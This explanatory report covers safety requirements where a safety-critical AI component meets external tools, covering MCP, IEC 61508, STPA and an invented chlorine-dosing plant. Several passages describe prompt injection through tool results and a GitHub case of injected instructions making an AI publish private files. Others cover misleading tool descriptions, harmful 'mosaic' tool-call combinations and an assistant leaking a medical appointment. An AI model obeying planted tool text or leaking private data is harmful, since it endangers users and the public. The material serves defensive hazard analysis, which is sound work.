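# Safety requirements at the interface between a safety-critical AI component and external tools

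## What the interface is and why safety standards care about it

An AI component is an AI model together with the software that runs it, treated as one part of a larger system. It is safety-critical if its failure could lead to death, injury or serious damage, as it could in a vehicle or a chemical plant. During operation, such a component often uses external tools, which are software, data sources and services whose development its makers do not control, such as a weather feed or another company's database. The interface between the component and a tool is every route by which data, commands, credentials or shared resources pass between them.

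Safety requirements at the interface specify what may pass between the AI component and an external tool, and what conditions must be met before the safety-critical side acts on what it receives. They are needed because the two sides were developed differently. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, notes that most industry-specific safety standards focus on system integration. They assume that the products being integrated already have a certificate or documented evidence from earlier use. An external tool usually has neither. Its supplier may have built it well, but for customers who would lose only an hour's work if it failed.

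### The tool-call loop

A language model on its own produces text and nothing else. Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, describes what follows in practice: the model suggests a list of steps, a person carries them out one by one, and the model has to guess at whatever it has not been shown. Tools take the person out of that position. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, describe the arrangement as a loop, which runs like this:

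1. The software around the model gives it a task and a list of the tools it can use.
2. The model plans, then produces either an answer or a tool call, which is a structured request that a tool do something, with the arguments for it.
3. The software passes the call to the tool. The model itself never touches the tool.
4. The tool returns a result, and the software adds it to the model's input.
5. The model plans again, now with the result in front of it.

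Step 5 matters most for safety. A tool that can only supply data still affects the next command, because the model bases that command on input that includes the data. Doshi and colleagues argue that the risk lies less in single tool calls than in their combination. They cite a case on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, in which instructions planted by an attacker led an AI system to read files from a private store and then publish their contents. Both operations are ordinary, and the harm came from doing one after the other.

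Tool use can cause harm without an attacker, even when every tool works as described. In an example that Doshi and colleagues constructed, an AI system managing a calendar finds a clash between a work meeting and a medical appointment. It moves the meeting, then emails the user's colleagues and mentions the appointment.

### What the Model Context Protocol standardises

Until recently, developers wrote a separate connection for each pairing of AI application and tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, gives these connections a common format. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), security guidance from the US National Security Agency, calls it the de facto standard for communication among AI-driven services. In their July release post, Model Context Protocol (2026), the protocol's maintainers reported close to half a billion monthly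 downloads of their main software kits.

Model Context Protocol (2025), the version of the protocol before the current one, defines three roles. A host is the application that contains the language model. A client is the connector inside the host, and a server is the service at the other end that offers tools or data. In most of the traffic, the client either requests a list of the server's tools or calls one of them.

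The current specification, the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires a server to declare a name, a plain-language description, and an input schema for each tool. The input schema is a machine-readable statement of the arguments the tool accepts. The server can also add an output schema for the results. When a call fails, for example because an argument is out of range, the client should pass the error to the model so that it can adjust the argument and try again, which means a refusal does not end the loop.

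All this fixes the form of the messages. A schema can require a temperature to be a number, but it cannot ensure that the number is correct. The specification also sets stricter validation requirements for servers than for clients. Servers *must* validate the inputs they receive, while clients *should* validate structured results against the output schema, and in technical specifications "should" allows departures with good reason. Similarly, there *should* always be a person able to deny a tool call. A safety engineer therefore cannot assume that a product validates results or lets a person deny tool calls just because it uses MCP.

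Approving a tool also doesn't guarantee that its behaviour will stay the same. In May 2026, the NSA warned that a server users already trust can often change its capabilities or its access to data without anyone approving the change. The maintainers revised the protocol in July, tightening the rules on authorisation and removing sessions, so that each request now carries its own identifying information. The revised protocol still allows a server's list of tools to change over time.

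MCP also covers only part of the interface. A tool may affect the AI component without any MCP message, through a shared file, through a direct database connection, or by using up memory on the same computer.

### Safety functions and integrity levels

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with safety achieved by active systems, such as a controller that shuts a valve when pressure gets too high. Its general standard is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission first published in 1998. Many industries have derived their own standards from it. IEC 61508 treats functional safety as one of several ways to achieve safety. *Functional safety and IEC 61508* (2004), an introductory guide, ranks removing or reducing hazards through design first, for example by storing less of a dangerous chemical so that a plant has less need of a controller to contain it.

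A safety function is a function that, when it works correctly, keeps the risk from a hazard tolerable. The definition in Schneider Electric's glossary, taken from a related standard for motor drives, ties each safety function to a specific hazardous event. "Stop the motor before its speed passes the limit" would therefore qualify, while "keep the plant safe" is too vague.

Once engineers have defined the function, they decide how reliably it must work. An integrity level is a grade of required rigour or reliability. IEC 61508 has safety integrity levels SIL 1 to SIL 4, with SIL 4 the strictest, and ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, has ASIL A to D. Lundteigen stresses that a SIL belongs to a particular safety function, not to the system that performs it. One controller may perform both a SIL 1 function and a SIL 3 function.

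For functions that work continuously as part of normal operation, the standard states each level as a range of dangerous failures per hour, meaning failures that leave the function unable to do its job. The ranges below are from Lundteigen, and the right-hand column converts them to failures per year, using 8,760 hours per year.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Roughly one dangerous failure in |
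|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | at least 10⁻⁹, under 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |
| SIL 3 | at least 10⁻⁸, under 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 2 | at least 10⁻⁷, under 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 1 | at least 10⁻⁶, under 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |

For functions that act only in an emergency, with less than one demand a year on average, the standard instead limits the probability that the function fails on demand. Lundteigen works through a case in which that probability is 0.005 and a demand comes once a year, so the hazardous event happens about once in 200 years. For a continuous function, by contrast, the rate of dangerous failures is equivalent to the rate of the hazard, according to Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*

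Nobody can confirm a rate of one failure per century by watching a single plant for a year, and the target failure rates leave out some kinds of failure. A SIL therefore also sets requirements for the effort that goes into the architecture, software, working procedures and development tools. A SIL 3 function has more and stricter requirements in all these areas than a SIL 1 function. For software, these requirements matter more than the failure rate because a program does not wear out. A software fault is present from the day someone writes it and causes a failure only under the right conditions. An external tool falls short of these requirements even if it has run for years without trouble, because its supplier can show little of the work that a SIL demands.

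The AI model has a similar problem. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) explains that data specify what a machine-learned component should do, and that this specification will always be incomplete because nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs. Engineers therefore cannot rely on the model to detect when a tool sends it something wrong. The standards are also being revised. The IEC (2025) put a draft third edition of the standard's definitions to a vote that February, though Lundteigen's text, updated in July 2026, still uses the 2010 edition.

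### Interference and dependence

An external tool can endanger a safety function in two ways, and they call for different remedies.

Interference means that the tool disturbs a safety function that does not need it. For example, a reporting program might fill the memory of a computer that also runs a shutdown routine, making the routine respond too late. Engineers prevent this by separating the two programs. If they can demonstrate that no failure in the reporting program would make the shutdown routine fail, they have shown freedom from interference, and the shutdown no longer depends on the quality of the reporting program.

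Dependence means that the safety function relies on what the tool supplies. If the shutdown routine takes its pressure reading from an outside service, a wrong reading defeats the routine even if the two programs are well separated. The engineers have to check the reading, get it from a second source, show that the service is good enough, or redesign the function to work without it.

Rules for industrial furnaces address both dependence and interference in adjacent lines. Informační systém Uvádění výrobků na trh, a Czech database of product requirements, reproduces wording tied to the ISO 13577 series. To remove a dependence, this wording requires a furnace's protective system to have sensors independent of the ordinary process controls. A note then allows the two systems to exchange operating information, but to prevent interference, the exchange must not be able to compromise the protective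 system.

Whether safety depends on a function also determines whether it counts as a safety function. Ordinary process control normally lies outside functional safety, but Lundteigen notes that control functions come within its scope when safety depends on their working continuously, as it does in railway signalling. A data feed on which safety continuously depends therefore seems to deserve the same scrutiny, whatever its supplier intended. The standards have detailed rules for systems that mix parts of different integrity levels, and much in those rules depends on whether a less critical part could make a more critical one fail.

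Doshi and colleagues observe that the results of a language model's tool calls often go into one shared input, where each can influence all the model's later reasoning. A result that the safety function doesn't need can therefore still alter the next command, even if the tool runs on a separate computer. The result can distract the model or contain a prompt injection, which is text in data that the model treats as an instruction.

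### Tools in operation and tools in development

In safety engineering, the word "tool" already has a meaning that is mostly different from the one in this report. According to In Compliance Magazine's *IEC 61508-3*, the software part of the IEC 61508 standard applies both to software that forms part of a safety-related system and to software that developers use to build one. The second group includes compilers, text editors and test programs, which the standard calls off-line support tools and sorts into three classes. The certification company UL (2024) describes class T1 as tools whose output cannot contribute, even indirectly, to the code that runs in the finished system, and gives a text editor as an example. A compiler falls outside T1 because its output is the running code.

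The external tools discussed here are used during operation. A faulty compiler leaves an error in a product before delivery, and engineers can then test that product as often as they like. A faulty forecast service gives a wrong answer while the plant is running, and nobody has seen that answer before. An extensive history of successful use, which UL lists among the grounds for trusting a development tool, is weaker evidence for an online service because it applies to the version that people used. The owner of a compiler can keep that version for ten years, but a subscriber to an online service gets whatever the supplier is running today.

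Some programs are used both during design and in operation. For example, engineers might use a simulator to design a control rule and later let the AI component query the same simulator during operation. Evidence that was adequate for the design work would not cover the live use.

### An example: chlorine dosing at a water plant

The following plant is invented, and so is everything about its equipment. An AI component built around a language model sets the dose of chlorine in drinking water. Too little chlorine leaves harmful organisms alive, and too much can harm the people who drink the water. The component uses four external tools:

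| Tool | Access | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Plant data records | read | recent flow, chlorine and water-quality measurements |
| Water-quality forecast from an outside company | read | expected changes in the incoming water |
| Set-point service | write | passes the chosen dose to the dosing controls |
| Maintenance ticket system | write | asks staff to inspect or repair equipment |

The plant's engineers identify protection against overdose as a safety function and assign it SIL 2. Because dosing never stops, they treat the function as continuous. It must therefore have fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, or fewer than one in about 114 years.

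*Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, joint guidance led by the US and Australian cyber security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC), advises real operators that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in industrial control. It also recommends limiting active control by AI without a person in the loop, and keeping a way to fall back on conventional automation or manual operation. The invented plant lets the AI component choose the dose, which makes the consequences of each connection easy to see, but this is not a reason to rely on the component to prevent an overdose.

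In one pass through the loop, the component reads the latest measurements and a forecast of murkier water after a storm, then sends a higher dose to the set-point service. It also opens a ticket because one chlorine sensor seems to be drifting. The dose depends on both sources of data. The overdose protection also depends on them if it takes its chlorine reading from the plant data records, but it need not if the designers give it its own sensor. The set-point service is directly on the path to the hazard, since a dose that it alters or repeats can reach the water. The ticket system can also affect dosing, even though dosing doesn't need it and the component only writes to it. Every tool call returns a result, and the ticket system's reply goes into the same input from which the model will choose the next dose.

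## Listing the connections and finding what can go wrong across them

An interface inventory lists every tool the AI component can reach, including any it has never used. If it listed only the tools needed for dosing, it would omit the maintenance ticket system, whose replies can change the next dose. Engineers decide which entries matter for safety after listing them all.

### The interface inventory

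The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises industrial operators to keep a full record of their operational technology, meaning the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. NCSC's *Maintaining a definitive view of your Operational Technology (OT) Architecture* (2025) recommends starting with the systems whose failure would do the most damage. It gives similar priority to third-party connections, particularly those that can change settings or control the process directly. At the water plant, the operator would therefore start with the set-point service.

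In *Secure connectivity for operational technology* (2026), NCSC advises operators to record, for each new connection, whether they need it, what a compromise could do, whether it would make the plant reliant on an outside service, and which senior person owns the risk. Operators should be honest about whether they need a connection, because removing it also removes its hazards.

For an AI component, the inventory also has to cover what each tool can do to the model's input, and how it might fail. A tool can be wrong, late, absent or hostile, and the consequences differ. The water plant's inventory might look like this:

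| | Plant data records | Water-quality forecast | Set-point service | Ticket system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | plant's IT staff, using a bought database | outside company | supplier of the dosing controls | outside company |
| Direction of data | in | in | out, with a confirmation back | out, with a reply back |
| Side effects | none | none | changes the dose | sends staff to equipment |
| Credentials | read-only account | subscription key | account that can write set-points | account that can open tickets |
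| Shared resources | plant network, model's input | internet link, model's input | plant network, model's input | internet link, model's input |
| Worst outcome if wrong | a false low reading causes an overdose | the dose rises for a storm that never comes | the controls get a dose nobody chose | staff repair the wrong sensor |
| If late | the dose suits water that has already passed | the dose changes after the water does | an old dose stays in force | a drifting sensor stays in use |
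| If absent | the component doses without measurements | no warning of murky water | the last dose stays in force | nobody inspects the sensor |
| If hostile | false readings drive the dose up | planted text tells the model to raise the dose | the service sends the highest dose the controls accept | planted text in a reply changes the next dose |

A wrong forecast does more harm than a missing one, so ignoring a doubtful forecast may be better than using it. A tool from an honest supplier also counts as "hostile" if an attacker has broken into the supplier's computers.

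### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

The inventory gives the worst outcome for each tool separately. To find out how tools, model and plant could combine to cause harm, engineers can use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that Nancy Leveson developed. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) starts from the premise that accidents can happen even when no component has failed. In one example, a car rental company in Washington state had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. When the cars travelled by ferry, the devices disabled them as designed, and the ferries could not unload until tow trucks came.

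Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, gives the same reason for applying the method to advanced AI: analysing components one at a time misses the properties that emerge when they interact. STPA has four steps, each illustrated here with the set-point service.

The first step is to define losses and hazards. A loss is any outcome that the people affected find unacceptable. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. For the water plant, the loss is illness among people who drink the water. One hazard is water leaving the plant with too much chlorine (H-1), and another is water leaving it with too little (H-2). A wrong forecast could cause either hazard, but engineers who started their analysis there could overlook other causes. Leveson and Thomas advise drawing the system's boundary around the parts its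 designers have some control over. That puts the forecast company's software outside the boundary and the plant's use of the forecast inside it.

**Step 2 is to draw the control structure**, a diagram of controllers, the commands they send and the feedback they receive. Each controller has a way of choosing commands and a process model, which represents the process it controls. At the plant, the AI component's "set dose" command passes through the set-point service to the dosing controls. The component receives feedback from the plant data records and other information from the forecast. A line in the diagram means that a command can be sent, but not that it will be carried out.

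**Step 3: Find the unsafe control actions.** A command can be unsafe in four ways: it is missing, it is given when it does harm, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts too long or stops too soon. Each entry has to state the circumstances that make the command unsafe. Murky water uses up chlorine, so a dose that suits storm water is too strong for clear water. This gives three entries, all of which lead to H-1:

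- UCA-1: The component does not lower the dose when the incoming water clears.
- UCA-2: The component sets a storm-water dose while the incoming water is clear.
- UCA-3: The component raises the dose hours before the storm water arrives.

The duration category needs no entries here. Each command sets a dose that holds until the next command, so UCA-1 already covers a dose that lasts too long. Every existing entry stays even though the plant has overdose protection, because STPA assumes that safeguards may fail.

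**Step 4 is to explain how the hazard could come about.** In one scenario for UCA-2, the forecast predicts a storm that misses the area, and the model gives the forecast more weight than the measurements. For security, Leveson and Thomas also ask whether an attacker could insert, fake, alter or block the information. An attacker who controlled the forecast could produce the same dose on purpose.

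A correct command can also lead to a hazard if it isn't carried out. Suppose the water clears and the component sends a lower dose. The set-point service confirms receipt but never passes the dose on. The component then operates as if the lower dose were in force, while the pump is still running at the higher one. Leveson and Thomas describe this as a common flaw, in which a controller assumes its earlier commands worked.

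Engineers then turn these findings into requirements:

- SR-1: While the incoming water is clear, the dosing controls must not apply a dose above the clear-water maximum, whatever the set-point service sends.
- SR-2: If the dosing controls receive no newly issued set-point within the time limit, they must hand dosing over to the conventional controller and alert the operators.

SR-2 also addresses H-2, because an old clear-water dose would be too weak once a storm arrived. For the same reason, it calls for the conventional controller rather than the lowest dose. Both requirements apply to the dosing controls, so neither depends on the model, the forecast or the set-point service working correctly. However, SR-1 does need a trustworthy measurement of the incoming water. The maximum dose and the time limit still need numbers, and the handbook also marks such values "TBD" in its examples.

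Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. STPA is their own method, so independent comparisons would be stronger evidence.

### From requirements to enforceable rules

The dosing controls can check SR-1 by comparing a number with a limit. Requirements about what a language model writes are harder to check. Doshi and colleagues address this problem using the calendar assistant that revealed a medical appointment. Its three tools list events, update an event and send an email. They chose a narrow assistant because precise safety requirements are difficult to write for a general-purpose one.

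Their version of STPA begins with the people affected, here the user and the other people attending an event. For each group, they ask what its members value and turn each value into a loss. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The attendees value timely news, so another loss is a delay in hearing of a change. They then work out which behaviours could cause each loss, and decide which losses are important enough to address. Two requirements follow:

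- REQ1: Notification emails contain only essential event details, and no private information unless the user has authorised it.
- REQ2: Whenever the assistant updates an event, it promptly notifies all the other attendees.

A model may follow these requirements most of the time, but software cannot test for "essential" or "promptly". Doshi and colleagues therefore rewrite each one as a specification. SPEC1 treats all event details, and anything derived from them, as private data that must be kept from people who are not attending. Every email must leave out data that its recipient is not allowed to see. SPEC2 requires one email to each attendee directly after every update.

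Some of the meaning changes in this step. An email full of irrelevant but harmless details would satisfy SPEC1 and still violate REQ1. Engineers using the method should therefore check each specification against the requirement it came from.

The specifications are then enforced through four tiers:

| Tier | What it does | Calendar example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | always refuses | private data may not go into an email |
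| Mustlist | requires a step | an email to each attendee must follow an update |
| Allowlist | permits without asking | the first notification to each attendee after an update |
| Confirmation | asks the user | including private information in an email |

The confirmation tier is only for ambiguous or high-stakes actions, because people who receive too many requests stop paying attention to them. Software separate from the model would intercept each tool call before it runs and apply all four tiers.

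The tiers can conflict. As the most conservative option, Doshi and colleagues suggest blocking all emails once the assistant has listed the user's events. Taken literally, this would also block the notifications that SPEC2 requires, because the assistant has to list events to find a clash.

SPEC1 also works only if the software can identify private data. MCP offers a few optional annotations and advises clients to treat tools as untrusted. Doshi and colleagues propose making three labels mandatory: what a tool can do (such as read, write or execute), whether its data are confidential, and whether its outputs are verified or untrusted. A rule could then stop confidential data from reaching any tool that writes to the outside world, and have the software ask the user when a label is "unsure".

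The tool's supplier provides the labels, and a false label would defeat such a rule. Doshi and colleagues think companies can probably trust the labels on their own tools, but that an open market would need trusted vendors or certification. The water plant has another problem because none of the three labels covers whether a number is accurate or recent.

To check the design, they modelled it in Alloy, a language for describing systems in formal logic. The model contains the assistant's steps, its tools and the labelled messages between them. It defines a leak as private data reaching an unauthorised tool. Alloy's analyser searches every possible sequence of steps, up to a fixed limit, for a leak. Without the rules, it quickly found leaks, such as private data in an email to an outsider. With the rules, it found none, and the assistant could still create an event, move it and notify the attendees.

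This shows that the rules prevent the modelled leaks within the limit without making the assistant useless. The result does not cover longer sequences, false labels or faults in the software that would enforce the rules. Doshi and colleagues did not test a running system, but they plan to build the enforcement software and try the process on real tools. They also caution that safety-critical settings may call for agents with very limited autonomy, or no agents at all.

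### Failures special to AI components

An AI component built around a language model chooses a tool and writes its arguments at each step, using whatever text is in its input, whereas a conventional controller calls the same function in the same way every time. This difference creates five kinds of failure that engineers should look for in step 4 of STPA.

**Misleading tool descriptions.** The model relies on a tool's description to know what the tool does. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a function labelled "deliver pizza" that fires a cannon. This is a position paper without experiments, but attacks of this kind exist. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys research in which tool descriptions bias a model's choices before any tool has run. A description written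 in good faith can also mislead. If the set-point service's description were "propose a dose" but the service applied the dose at once, the model might use it to try out ideas.

An AI component can call the wrong tool. *FAMA* (2026) describes a customer-service system that processes a return when the customer wanted an exchange, even though it could have inferred the right choice from the context.

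**Unsafe arguments.** *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) identifies wrong arguments as the most common way an otherwise reasonable plan goes wrong during execution. Sometimes the model picks the wrong value from an earlier tool result that also contained the correct one, a failure *FAMA* also describes. In other cases, the request leaves a value out, and *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) cites research showing that models tend to invent a plausible one instead of asking for it.

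An invented value is dangerous because it can pass the tool's input schema. *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (2026) therefore counts calls that break the schema separately from calls that satisfy it but do not suit the task.

**The AI system can take a tool's output as an instruction.** Jing and colleagues call this the basic failure between an AI system and its tools. Prompt injection exploits it, and defences have to account for data and instructions reaching the model as the same kind of text.

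**Calls that are harmless alone can be unsafe in combination.** Bellay and colleagues call these "mosaic" actions. Suppose the AI component opens a ticket asking staff to take a chlorine sensor away for cleaning, then raises the chlorine dose. Either step could be reasonable, but together they raise the dose while nobody can measure the result. A check applied to each call separately would allow both.

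The rate of such failures depends heavily on the model and the task. In a 2024 test called ToolEmu, even the safest system had tool-related failures 23.9% of the time, but models have changed too much for that figure to describe current ones. The kinds of failure are more useful to a hazard analyst than the rates. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) sorted more than 3,600 records of failed tasks, and its tool-use failures include calls never made, calls with wrong arguments and calls in the wrong sequence. These correspond closely to the first three types of unsafe control action in STPA. However, a language model did the sorting, and although its results closely matched when it repeated the work, that does not show they were correct.

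### Finding where a failure began

One incident can include several of these failures. To decide where it started, Jing and colleagues divide an AI system's surroundings into five boundaries:

- user–agent, where a person's requests come in
- agent–tool, where the system gains access to outside capabilities
- agent–execution, where a decision becomes a real action
- agent–agent, where AI systems exchange messages
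- system–environment, where web pages, documents and other outside content come in

Each interface has limits on trust, authority, capability and stored state. Data can cross an interface safely as long as they stay within those limits. A failure is attributed to the first interface where something exceeds them, and any effects on later interfaces count as spread.

If a planted sentence in the forecast makes the component raise the dose, the failure starts at the agent–tool boundary, where the model treats data as a command. It spreads to the agent–execution boundary when the set-point service receives the new dose. A limit on the dose would contain the damage there, but the same sentence could still lead the model to open false tickets. Jing and colleagues warn that strong protection at one interface does not make the whole system safe.

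Choosing the first boundary takes judgement, as they acknowledge. If the forecast company had copied the sentence from a public weather bulletin, an engineer could argue for the system–environment boundary instead. The research they survey is uneven. Tests of attacks through users and outside content are fairly mature, but there is less systematic work on checking actions before they take effect and on how failures spread, both of which matter a great deal to a plant.

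The five boundaries are designed for finding losses of isolation. A forecast can be wrong without any attack, stay within all the limits, and still cause an overdose. Engineers therefore need STPA to find ordinary errors as well as the boundaries to trace attacks.

### Where hazard analysis misses failures

Engineers using STPA can examine only the connections they have put in the control structure diagram. Leveson and Thomas note that this diagram does not usually show purely physical relationships, such as two components being close together. It could also omit the connection between two programs that share a computer's memory but exchange no commands or feedback, so the inventory needs its row for shared resources.

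The method also depends on the engineers' imagination. An analyst can miss circumstances in which a command is unsafe, even though Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe control action "provably complete". Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, presents a more formal procedure for the last step. Its aims include helping new practitioners who get stuck and giving reviewers a way to find missing scenarios.

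AI makes that task harder. In conventional software, engineers can read the rules a controller uses to choose its commands, but a trained model has no such rules. *RL-STPA* (2026) argues that the steps of STPA need reinterpreting for controllers that learned their behaviour through trial and error. Bellay and colleagues point out that a small change in a generative model's input can produce a large change in its output. The plant's engineers might examine how the component responds to one storm warning and learn little about how it would respond to the same warning in different words.

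Engineers can use a language model to suggest more scenarios, but the model may also miss hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) treats such an assistant as a safety-relevant system and applies STPA to it, producing 21 principles for the analysis the assistant writes and 8 for the software and people around it.

A hazard analysis also goes out of date. CISA and ASD's ACSC list process models that drift over time among the risks of using AI in industrial control. When a supplier changes a tool, the inventory no longer describes it accurately. NCSC (2025) defines its record of a system as one that operators update continually, and the hazard analysis needs updating whenever an entry changes.

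Finally, STPA is a worst-case analysis and does not estimate how likely the worst cases are. It can show that the water plant needs SR-1, but not that the equipment enforcing SR-1 will be reliable enough for SIL 2.

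## Deciding whether the stricter standard must cover the tool

The water plant's engineers gave overdose protection SIL 2 and must now decide which software that level covers. If they left out a program that could disable the protection, their SIL 2 claim would be invalid. If they extended the level to everything the AI component connects to, the forecast company would have to rebuild its service under IEC 61508 for one customer. Extending a safety-critical part's integrity level to whatever it connects to is called propagation.

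### The highest-level rule

By default, IEC 61508-3, the software part of the general standard, applies the strictest requirement on any function to the software as a whole. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)*, a guide for developers and assessors, states that software performing both safety and non-safety functions counts as safety-related in its entirety. Software performing safety functions of different SILs takes the highest of those SILs. Designers can avoid both results by showing that the functions are adequately independent, and they must document their justification.

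The guide tells assessors to look for separation of every shared resource, including memory, processor time, inputs and outputs, and the operating system's own data. Where the separation is incomplete, the designers must show that they control each violation. The highest level applies until someone shows independence, so missing evidence counts against exempting a program from the stricter standard.

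Other industries have their own versions of the rule:

| Standard | Field | Grades, strictest first | What lets a part take a lower grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508-3 | general | SIL 4 to 1 | independence |
| ISO 26262-9 | road vehicles | ASIL D to A | criteria for coexistence |
| DO-178C | aircraft | level A to E | partitioning |
| IEC 62304 | medical device software | class C to A | segregation |

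The standards use different terms, but each requires evidence that a fault in the lower-grade part cannot make the higher-grade part fail. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* sets out the coexistence criteria in clause 6 of part 9. Clause 7 covers dependent failures, in which one element's failure is linked to another's.

These rules govern the software inside a system. The forecast service runs on another company's computers, so the highest-level rule does not automatically cover it. The rule does cover the program that fetches the forecast if that program shares a computer with the overdose protection. If the protection relied on the forecast to trigger, the service would perform part of the safety function, and the engineers could no longer treat it as outside the system.

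### Maximum and Mixed ASIL designs

ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electrical and electronic manufacturers' association, compares two ways to build a control unit that has both safety-related and other software. In a "Maximum ASIL Design", developers build all of the software to the highest ASIL that any function in the unit needs. In a "Mixed ASIL Design", they build each part to its own level and add a mechanism that protects the more critical parts from the less critical ones. Each design has costs:

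| | Maximum ASIL | Mixed ASIL |
|---|---|---|
| Development effort | strictest methods for all software | strictest methods only for safety-related parts and the separating mechanism |
| Design complexity | no separation to design | separation to design, often with a rebuild of older, tightly coupled software |
| Speed | no penalty | some loss from memory protection and switching between parts |
| Spread of errors | nothing in the design stops it | the mechanism can stop or detect some of it |
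| Third-party software | difficult, because its development is often unknown or beyond the buyer's influence | possible where the software is not safety-related |

ZVEI describes the Maximum design as typical when much of the software is safety-related, and the Mixed design as typical when little of it is or when the unit must include third-party software. For most external tools, the last row of the table determines the choice of design. The water plant cannot make an outside weather company follow SIL 2 methods, so its engineers need some form of Mixed design.

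A Mixed design can achieve freedom from interference by preventing interference, or by detecting it in time and limiting its effects. Detection is enough only if the system can fall back to a reduced mode that is still safe. The plant has such a mode: under SR-2, the conventional controller takes over dosing when set-points stop arriving.

### The level of the separating mechanism

ZVEI requires developers to build the separating mechanism to the highest ASIL in the control unit. This is because engineers who leave a tool at a low level have no basis for claiming that it seldom misbehaves, so they have to assume that it will misbehave whenever the mechanism fails. On that assumption, the safety function fails at least as often as the mechanism does.

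Suppose the plant's separating mechanism has 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per hour, or about one every 14 months. SIL 2 requires a rate below about one every 114 years. The protection would miss its target by a factor of at least 100, however good its sensors and valves were.

The combined failure rate of the parts must also be low enough for SIL 2. If the protection needs a sensor, a controller, a shut-off valve and the separating mechanism, and each has 3 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, each part is within the SIL 2 range, but together they have 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, which is only SIL 1. The engineers therefore have to divide the allowed failure rate among the parts before they choose any of them.

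A simple mechanism, such as a fixed limit on a number, is far easier to develop to SIL 2 than software that interprets text. A second language model that reviews the first one's tool calls might catch many mistakes, but the engineers could not use it as the only barrier, because it would lack the same evidence that the first model lacks.

### The case for propagation

The first argument for extending the level to a tool is that a safety function can be no more reliable than the parts it depends on. According to ZVEI, the integrity of mixed software cannot exceed that of its weakest element without further measures. If the plant's protection relied on a forecast that was badly wrong once a month, the forecast alone would cause about 1.4 × 10⁻³ dangerous failures per hour, over a thousand times the SIL 2 limit.

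Common causes of failure are more a reason to distrust claims of independence than a reason to raise the tool's level. Two programs may seem independent while relying on the same power supply, login service or software library, and one fault there can disable both. Building both programs to SIL 2 would not remove a shared power supply. The IEC has added requirements on common cause failures to the draft third edition of IEC 61508-2, the part of the standard that covers hardware and whole systems.

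The strongest argument for applying the stricter standard to the tool is that it can reduce faults nobody has thought of, because careful specification, review and testing do not depend on knowing in advance where a fault will do damage. When engineers argue that a tool cannot interfere with the safety-critical component, they consider only the routes they know about.

### The case against propagation

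An online service can rarely meet an integrity level, because its supplier can replace the assessed version at any time. Even if the forecast company followed every requirement, its program could work perfectly and still predict a storm that never came, because meeting an integrity level does not make the weather more predictable.

The prospects are better for software the plant can keep unchanged, such as a program library. In 2016, the IEC published a specification for reusing existing software in safety functions. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), the draft third edition of the software part, incorporates that specification and extends it to systematic capability 3 and 4. Systematic capability is a grade from 1 to 4 for how well an element's development guards against design faults, and it corresponds to the SIL the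 element can support.

ZVEI warns that software developed to an ASIL is not error-free, and that a Maximum design does nothing to stop the remaining errors from spreading. The 61508 Association reproduces an advisory scale of rigour from IEC 61508-3, on which the lowest grade is the recommended minimum for SIL 1 and SIL 2. That grade includes field trials and tests based on judgement, with few or no objective criteria for passing. For SIL 3, the advice is to use methods with objective criteria where available. A weather service that met the recommended minimum for SIL 2 could still contain serious faults.

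*Software-Richtlinien für IEC 61508*, a chapter by a critic of the standard, argues that IEC 61508-3 doesn't require developers to demonstrate any property of the finished software. It proposes a mandatory, precise specification that developers would have to check for consistency and relative completeness. If the critic is right, a SIL is better evidence of how developers worked than of how their program will behave.

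Finally, propagation divides engineers' effort among more software. The 61508 Association's guide tells designers to keep the safety-related part of the software as small as practicable, because a small part is less likely to contain errors and is easier to test. Raising four external tools to SIL 2 would make that part larger, and engineers would spend their time on a ticket system instead of the few hundred lines of code that limit the dose.

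Propagating the stricter standard to the tool is therefore a good default, because engineers must then prove that a tool can be exempted. But it is usually a poor design, because most suppliers cannot provide what the standard requires, and meeting it would not remove the errors that matter most in a data service. The argument about unknown defects is still strong where the tool and the safety function share a computer, since a defect in the tool can affect the safety function through many routes, some of them hard to see. The argument is weaker where the only connection is a single number that the safety function can check.

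### When the safety function needs the tool's data

Freedom from interference does not make it safe to depend on a tool's output. ZVEI uses the term "silent software" for software that does not disturb the memory of other programs. Such software can still report a chlorine level of 0.5 milligrams per litre when the true level is 5.

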